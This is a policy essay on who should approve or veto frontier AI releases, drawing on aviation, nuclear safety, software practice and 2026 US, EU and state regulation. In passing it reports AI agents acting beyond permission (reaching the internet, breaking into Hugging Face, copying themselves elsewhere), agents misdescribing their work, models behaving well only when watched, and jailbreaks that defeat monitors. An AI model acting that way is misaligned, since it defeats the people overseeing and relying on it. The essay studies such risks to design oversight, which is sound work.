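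Aviation's incident reporting would carry over to AI much better. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American crashes, is independent of the FAA, which certifies aircraft. NASA runs a confidential system for reporting near misses, and the FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. A similar system for AI would have given OpenAI's staff somewhere to report the agent that reached the internet without permission in May 2026, weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, and other companies could have learned from the report.

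#### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can still approve an unsafe product, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without action by the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed less than five months later, killing 157.

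The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that Boeing had been under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Boeing employees also did certification work on the FAA's behalf, a practice that Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes as nearly universal in aircraft manufacturing. The practice exists because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the agency would otherwise need many more staff. But it requires those engineers to be willing to delay their own employer's product.

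According to the committee's report, as quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, which helped it avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports that FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing".

Good Morning America reports that after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 45 years, or roughly one every three years, if Boeing didn't change MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and grounded it only after the second crash.

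The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Stephen Dickson, who headed the FAA at the time, denied that the certification system was broken. But Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, so there is evidence for the central complaint besides the committee's report.

AI companies have even more control over their own approval than Boeing had. They decide which risk category a model belongs in, and a lower category means fewer safeguards, much as a lower classification for MCAS meant less scrutiny. OpenAI put Astra in its highest category for hacking, so companies don't always choose a lower category to avoid safeguards. Still, an AI regulator would need its own testers, and should have to publish its reasons whenever its managers overrule those testers.

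The MAX also shows the danger of reviewing only what has changed. Boeing certified it as a new version of an aircraft the FAA had first approved in 1967. Shorter reviews for updated AI models would save a lot of time, but the company shouldn't decide whether a new function is minor.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear engineers assume that people and equipment will fail, and add further protection for when they do. They call this defence in depth. A reactor has four physical barriers between its radioactive material and the public: the fuel pellets, their metal cladding, the sealed cooling system and the containment building. IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels of protection for keeping those barriers intact. An AI agent that runs on its developer's computers could have rough counterparts:

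| Level | In a nuclear plant | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent faults | Cautious design, high-quality construction | Training the agent to respect its permissions, and testing whether it does |
| 2. Notice and control them | Control and surveillance systems | Monitors that pause the agent |
| 3. Control foreseeable accidents | Engineered safety systems | A sealed environment and an automatic shutdown |
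| 4. Limit severe accidents | Accident management by staff | Staff who can cut the agent off from other systems |
| 5. Reduce harm outside | Off-site emergency response | Warning the victims and helping them recover |

AI companies have worked mostly on the first two levels. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI was very weak on the fifth level, taking 83 days to tell the Australian government.

The levels have to be independent. If each of five levels fails one time in ten, and the failures are unrelated, all five will fail together one time in 100,000. But if a single event disables all five one time in 1,000, disasters will be about 100 times as common, and that event will cause nearly all of them. The advisory group names fires, floods and earthquakes as events that could do this. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami cut off the plant's cooling by flooding its backup generators and electrical equipment.

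AI safeguards can also share a weakness. One jailbreak may work on both a model and a monitor built from a similar model. A company can reduce this problem by adding controls that don't depend on any model's output, such as physically disconnecting a test machine from the internet.

The IAEA's advisers also write that having several protections doesn't justify operating a plant when one is missing. AI companies could adopt this rule immediately. It would have required OpenAI to have a monitor running before restarting the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach.

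Nuclear licensing would be harder to copy. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build and run two reactors in 2008, got their licence in 2012, and began selling power from the first in 2023. Inspectors work permanently at American plants, and operators need approval for changes that could significantly affect safety. No frontier developer could update its models on such a schedule. But a nuclear licence covers building and running the plant, even if it has sold no electricity. An AI licence could similarly cover testing and internal deployment, which rules about release don't cover.

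Nuclear regulators also plan for intelligent attackers. The American regulator specifies how strong an attack a plant must withstand, and stages mock attacks to check. An AI regulator could likewise require a model's safeguards to survive, say, five experts working for 100 hours each. GPT-5.5 would initially have failed, since the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours. Unlike an attack on a plant, a jailbreak can spread online in a day, so the company would have to repeat the test often.

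### Ordinary software

Most software can be released without permission, but careful companies set their own rules. One is the canary release, in which an update goes to a small share of traffic first. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of an update that makes 20% of requests fail. If it first goes to 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests will fail while engineers find the fault. They compare the update with the old version running at the same time, because a difference from last week's results could reflect a change in the users.

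An error budget is a limit on failures. If a service's target is to handle 99.9% of requests correctly, it may fail on 1,000 in a million. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a sample policy, requires a team that exceeds its budget over four weeks to stop all releases except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent faults. It also requires an investigation of any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* argues that error budgets remove much of the conflict between those who want to launch and those who must keep the service running, because both accept the rule in advance.

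Both methods suit frequent updates, which approval regimes handle badly. Their weakness is that an AI product's failures can be hard to measure. A web server reports its own errors, but an AI agent that misdescribes its work looks successful unless somebody checks. An error budget also makes sense only for harms that a company can accept in small numbers, so it should not cover pathogens.

#### Do fast teams break more things?

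Software engineers have some evidence that speed and stability can go together. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in mid-2025. Its report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth, because the best two groups of teams, almost 40% of the sample, did well on both.

That doesn't show that going faster makes a team safer, since skilled teams may simply be better at everything. The same survey found that teams using more AI delivered more changes and had more failures. A newer DORA report apparently found the same thing. According to a blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), the report links AI adoption to rises of 242% in incidents per code change and almost 60% in monthly incidents. Both numbers can describe the same teams only if those teams made less than half as many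 changes as before, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Better evidence may be slow to arrive, since Google has decided to stop the annual DORA survey, according to Coelho (2026) in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*. The article also quotes Anthropic as saying it merged over 30,000 code changes a day in September 2026, up from about 2,500 in May.

Fast software teams stay stable partly by making each change small and easy to reverse. This supports quick updates to a filter or an app, but it is a much weaker argument for launching a considerably more capable model every few weeks, because that is a large change whose effects may be hard to undo.

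### One release under the rules that carry over

Suppose a company is finishing an agent for coding and office work. A month before training ends, it sends an outside regulator its test plan and a list of the uses it wants approved. The list excludes writing exploits and making payments without a person's consent. Staff can't use the agent until every layer of protection is running.

For the first four weeks after training, the regulator's own testers examine the agent and attack its safeguards. Then 400 firms try it for six weeks. Software randomly divides a million tasks evenly between the new agent and the old one. The regulator allows at most five unauthorised actions per 10,000 tasks. If the old agent takes four per 10,000 and the new one takes six, the trial will record about 200 unauthorised actions by the old agent and 300 by the new one. Chance would almost never cause a gap that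 large, and the new agent is over its limit of 250, so the company has to fix it. With only 10,000 tasks for each agent, the totals would have been about four and six, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

If the agent passes, the regulator takes two weeks to decide and publishes its reasons. The company then opens the agent to a small share of customers and gradually to the rest. If customers give it ten million tasks in four weeks, the limit is 5,000 unauthorised actions, and above that the company may release only fixes. A single severe incident triggers an automatic shutdown and a report to independent investigators within three days. Small updates go through a canary release, but a new tool or a large jump in ability needs fresh approval.

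This would take about 12 weeks from the end of training to approval. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks apart, so a company that overlapped its reviews could release models about as often as OpenAI does now, though each would come up to three months later. The trial would catch common faults but would probably miss a one-in-a-million fault, or a model that behaves well only when its inputs suggest it is being watched. The company would depend on its layers of protection for those. A developer of open weights would have to satisfy the regulator completely before publication, because most of the later steps would be impossible.

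### Objections

People can die while waiting for a drug or an AI model to be approved. Medicine partly addresses this through expanded access, which lets some seriously ill patients take an unapproved drug when they have no good alternative. An AI regulator could similarly give early access to medical researchers and people who defend software from attack. It should also exempt urgent safety fixes from delays, as error budgets do, because delaying such fixes makes people less safe.

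Approval rules may benefit large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. A $20 million review would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 50% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million. Limiting the rules to frontier models would help, since anyone who can afford to train one can probably afford the review. For a small developer with only six months of cash left, the delay might do more harm than the fee. A regulator may also get too close to the few companies it deals with every day, as Boeing's influence over the FAA suggests.

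The most serious objection is that these rules depend on a kind of science that AI lacks. Aircraft engineers can calculate how often two sensors will fail together, but there is no comparable way to predict how often an AI agent will deceive its user in an untested situation. In 2022 Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, urged safety researchers to write detailed specifications of how AI should behave in each application and how much error to tolerate. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* argues that writing such specifications for AGI is a waste of time, but accepts that Achiam's point contains a fair criticism of OpenAI and the other companies racing to build AGI.

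Governments regulated other fields before the science was complete. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 Americans, Congress required drug makers to show that new drugs were safe. It didn't require proof that they worked until 1962. The demand for evidence helped make controlled trials routine. An approval rule for AI might similarly push companies to invent better tests. But it could also lead them to pass inadequate tests and present the certificate as proof of safety, which would be worse than having no certificate if customers relied on it.

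*Certified Safe* favours seriously considering approval rules but recommends a good deal of preparation before governments apply them to frontier models. Some of the other borrowed rules need much less preparation. A government could require incident reports and ban companies from running agents with monitoring switched off without first settling how to measure whether a model is safe.

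## Who should be able to stop a release?

A drug maker needs the FDA's permission to sell a new drug, but most AI models reach the public because their developer decides they are ready. Employees, governments and courts can sometimes stop a launch too, or punish one afterwards. Ideally, whoever holds a veto would know the model well, gain nothing from its release and be able to enforce a refusal. Nobody meets all three conditions:

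| Who | What they know | What they gain from a launch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Nearly everything the company knows | Revenue and a higher share price | Delay or cancel it |
| Board committee | Mostly what executives tell it | Less, if its members own no shares | Order a delay, if it has that power |
| Employees | A great deal about their own work | Often shares in the company | Warn people or resign |
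| Government | What companies share and its own testers find | No profit, but perhaps political advantage | Block or withdraw a model, if the law allows |
| Courts | Internal documents, often years later | Nothing | Award damages or order changes |

### Executives and boards

Executives can stop a release faster than anyone else because they see test results immediately and don't need evidence that would satisfy a judge. But they are responsible for the company's revenue, and the public would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. A board committee is supposed to correct for this conflict of interest.

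OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, two weeks after the company launched GPT-4o. Sam Altman was one of the first members. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair. Executives brief the committee on the safety tests for major models, and it can delay a launch until they have dealt with its concerns.

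The committee's power became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring. OpenAI agreed that the committee would belong to the nonprofit that controls the company and could halt a release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter would sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. On safety questions, the company's directors would have to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits.

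This veto is strong on paper, but the committee depends on executives for most of its information, and outsiders can't tell how it uses its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but he wouldn't say whether it had ever done so. It's also not clear what part the committee played when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could publish how many launches the committee has delayed each year without revealing any secrets.

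Two events involving OpenAI raise doubts about internal vetoes. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had begun testing an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board the two companies had set up to review such releases. And in November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. That dispute wasn't about one launch, but a board that can't enforce a dismissal might also struggle to hold back a product that staff and investors badly want to sell.

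More companies may soon have such committees. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have told the White House that they will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by January 31, 2027. They also promised to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The committees will review whether the companies keep their promises, a much narrower role than deciding whether a model may launch.

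### Employees

Engineers and testers often learn about a fault first, but they can stop a launch only by persuading someone more senior. If they fail, they can report the danger outside the company or resign.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo did not sign, although he believed refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

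Most American whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, and launching a model after too little testing is usually legal. California partly closed this gap with SB 53, its frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. The law protects employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks. If they reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, they can report it to the state's attorney general, the federal government or a suitable person inside the company. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, tell them each month how it is responding, and inform directors of the reports every quarter.

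SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Someone who thinks a chatbot is making lonely users dependent on it would probably not qualify for protection, and neither would a safety tester who goes to a newspaper. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader. It covers most people who work for a company and sometimes protects them when they go public, for example if the authorities have ignored a report. The European Commission opened a confidential channel for reports about AI in November 2025. In the United States, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI whistleblowers nationally.

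Resigning attracts more attention, as David Robinson and Jacob Coxon found, but it uses up the employee's influence. The usual argument for staying is that a company may become less careful if it loses its most worried staff. Yoshua Bengio replies, in effect, that staying helps a company build something it can't control. Neither resigning nor staying has visibly stopped a launch. A warning to an official is useful only if the official can act on it, and SB 53 gives California's attorney general no power to hold back a model.

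### What the US government did in 2026

The Trump administration came into office opposed to AI regulation. It began to change course in April 2026, after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026),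 an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The 30 days come before the first partners get the model, so a company that stages its release might show officials the model well over a month before the public sees it. The order also says that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced a model off the market. On June 12 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could have access to the company's Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone.

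According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The government was apparently worried that a jailbreak reported by Amazon might give unapproved users Fable's hacking abilities. One official told Axios that the model should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own systems.

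Other agencies did not review the letter before it went out. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners. It said that it had done so at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Altman called this "bad news" on X. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it didn't believe such a process should become the "long-term default".

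The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days offline, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, 12 days after the limited release.

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

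#### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system. Under a licensing system, the government sets the standard a product must meet, decides who may have it early and says when everyone else can. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues at length that the administration now does all three. No single step amounted to licensing, but after June 12 every developer knew what could happen to a company that launched against the government's wishes. In a Lawfare article (Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*), he sets out the questions that the unpublished framework leaves open.

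People with very different politics agree with him. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the arrangement an involuntary preapproval regime. Transformer, whose editors generally favour oversight of dangerous models, calls it the worst version of a licensing system, because the decision relied on no formal tests or agreed thresholds and came after customers had started using the model.

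The evidence for Conner's view is strong for June and July but weaker for the autumn, when Google launched four models in seven weeks. Either the reviews were quick, or they overlapped, or the government didn't ask for many. Outsiders can't tell which, because they don't know what the framework covers.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping its hacking tests secret. A developer could train a model to pass a published test, and a foreign government could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. Neither reason justifies keeping the procedure secret, because the government could tell companies who makes the decision, how long it may take and how to appeal without revealing the tests.

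Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out political motives. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic was fighting in court. The June order may have been a sincere response to a dangerous jailbreak, but the first company it hurt was one the administration already disliked. Conner imagines the government approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic one. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned in May that later administrations would use any regulatory choke point as a tool of political power.

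The legal basis is also awkward. A White House order can't create a mandatory permit system without support from a statute, and courts would quickly stop an attempt, according to an analysis by Just Security, a legal forum. Export control law does supply a statute, but Congress didn't have in mind chatbots that Americans use at home. The law also exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency in court, so a company may have little chance of a quick appeal, even if the agency made a mistake.

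### Europe, California and New York

Other governments' published rules give officials little power before a launch. The EU's are the strictest, and its AI Act has special duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties before release | Evaluate the model and reduce serious risks | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Much the same as California |
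| Reporting serious incidents | Usually within 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Can officials stop a release? | They can restrict or withdraw a model | No | No |

A developer doesn't need the European Commission's approval to launch a model. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to launch only if they judge the risks acceptable, and to send the Commission a report on the model at about the time of launch. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can demand information, test the model itself and order the company to restrict or recall it. Because these powers apply after launch, they would be nearly useless for a model whose weights are already public.

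The two state laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. That would have helped with Grok 4, since xAI would have had to publish a report on the model when it launched. But a company could publish an alarming report, launch the same day and still comply. The fines are also small. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, a $1 million fine is less than an hour's revenue, whereas a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $300 million.

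SB 53 also covers fewer incidents than it seems to. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, though some cases of a model deceiving its developer count too. Most of the agent incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026 probably would not have qualified.

Legislators in both states tried to go further and forbid developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature included this ban in the version of RAISE it passed in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed it. California's legislature passed a similar ban in 2024 in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Under such a ban, the company still decides first whether to release a model, but a court can decide later whether the risk was reasonable.

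### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
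| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| What a release requires | Government approval | Meeting federal safety standards | Evaluation, but no binding federal standards |

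MONITOR would turn the present arrangement into a formal licensing system, in which a model stays unreleased until a regulator approves it. Under FRONTIER, a model can be released unless the government blocks it. If the regulator is slow or short of staff, MONITOR is therefore more likely to cause needless delay, and FRONTIER is more likely to let a dangerous model through.

SAFE AI is the most ambitious of the three. Its evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release, so the law would cover systems like the research model behind the Hugging Face breach. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and due process, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release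 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Its main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the government would have few of the standards meant to govern how it uses that power. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks apart, and at that pace it would launch about seven more models in those 18 months.

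The proposals have become stricter since the summer. The original FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of the new version of FRONTIER, though, and Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but they would still need the signature of a president who in September rejected calls to regulate AI.

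A narrower bill would make sure that a veto could be carried out. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Companies that host their own models can mostly do this already. The requirement is much harder to meet for models with open weights, or for agents that have copied themselves to somebody else's computers.

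### Courts

Courts usually act after somebody has been hurt, but a company that expects to pay for the harm its product causes has a financial reason to hold the product back. This doesn't require any official to understand the model before its release.

When a victim sues a company for negligence or over a defective product, the company may reply that it tested for as long as its rivals did. Judge Learned Hand rejected this kind of defence in 1932, in *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast because they had no working radios to receive the weather reports that would have kept them in harbour. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand found the owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap and obvious precaution.

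Industry custom still counts as evidence of what is reasonable, so an AI company that does less than its rivals is in a weak position, but matching them may not protect it. If every developer gives outside testers three days, a jury could decide that all of them should have given three weeks, particularly if the companies' own staff had asked for more time. This partly answers the worry that competition lowers standards.

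The law on chatbots is still unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, including product liability claims over the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The Raines' case against OpenAI hasn't reached a verdict either.

Even clear liability law would deter some launches better than others. It works reasonably well when a victim can trace an injury to one product and the company can afford to pay, but badly when someone makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help, because nobody may ever learn which chatbot it was. SAFE AI would help with a different problem. It would make developers liable for the unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

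#### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can enforce the federal ban on deceptive and unfair business practices without waiting for a victim to sue. A claim is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them, such as how carefully a company tested a model. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This test resembles Hand's comparison of burden and risk.

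The commission usually can't fine a company for a first offence under this law, but it can obtain an order that controls what the company does next and seek fines if the company breaks it. In 2021 it reached a settlement that made Everalbum, which ran a photo app, delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures, and an order like that can take a product off the market.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation it had begun that summer. CBS News reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has said that the investigation could be expensive and lead to changes in how it designs its models. These are demands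 for evidence and do not mean that either company broke the law.

The investigation could make voluntary promises more valuable. If a company tells the public that an independent auditor checks its models and no auditor does, the FTC may be able to treat the statement as deceptive. But this rewards vagueness, since a company that promises nothing about its testing can't be caught breaking a promise.

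Stan reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the commission, is also a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed the December and January deadlines with the AI companies. He is therefore negotiating with some of the companies his agency is investigating.

### Can government testers stay independent?

A regulator can become too friendly with the industry it oversees, as the FAA did with Boeing. In AI, political pressure may be the bigger danger. In November the Associated Press reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office as well (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The story doesn't prove that anyone changed a test result, but a company that fails a test will find it easier to blame politics if the testers answer to the president's staff.

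Conner would let the government restrict a model only temporarily, and would require public disclosure, court review and perhaps a chance for Congress to overrule the decision. This seems a sensible compromise. Losing Fable 5 for nineteen days was a nuisance for most customers, but it would have been worth it to prevent a serious attack. An indefinite ban on the same evidence would be much harder to justify. Giving the government a deadline to object, such as the 30 days the FDA has before a drug trial, would also limit delay, since the launch could go ahead if the government raised no objection.

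### Releases that move elsewhere

A company can avoid one government's veto by launching in another country. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next image-capable models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Europeans then went without a product available elsewhere, and the rules made nobody outside Europe safer. American companies can't escape their own government so easily, since export controls apply wherever the customer is.

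Foreign developers are a bigger gap. The White House framework relies on cooperation with developers and doesn't restrict open models once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). RANE argues that holding back American models risks handing Chinese rivals a victory. That objection is serious for a long delay but much weaker for a delay of a few weeks, because open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months.

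A government could also try to stop the publication of weights, but only beforehand. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help if they apply at the right points. American courts might object on free speech grounds. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish encryption software abroad. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rule violated free speech, but the court later withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before there was a final answer. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is similarly unclear whether model weights count as speech, but he recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system.

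### One veto or several?

Several bodies could each hold a veto. Suppose a board committee, an outside auditor and a regulator each catch 70% of dangerous releases and wrongly stop 5% of safe ones. If any of them can stop a launch and their mistakes are unrelated, 2.7% of dangerous releases get through. But about 14% of safe ones are stopped, compared with 5% under a single veto.

The three would probably make related mistakes, because they may all rely on test results from the same company. If they always miss the same faults, 30% of dangerous releases will still get through, however many people have to approve them. A second veto therefore adds most when its holder has separate evidence. SAFE AI's government evaluators would have it if they could run their own tests and report the results without needing permission from the company or the White House.
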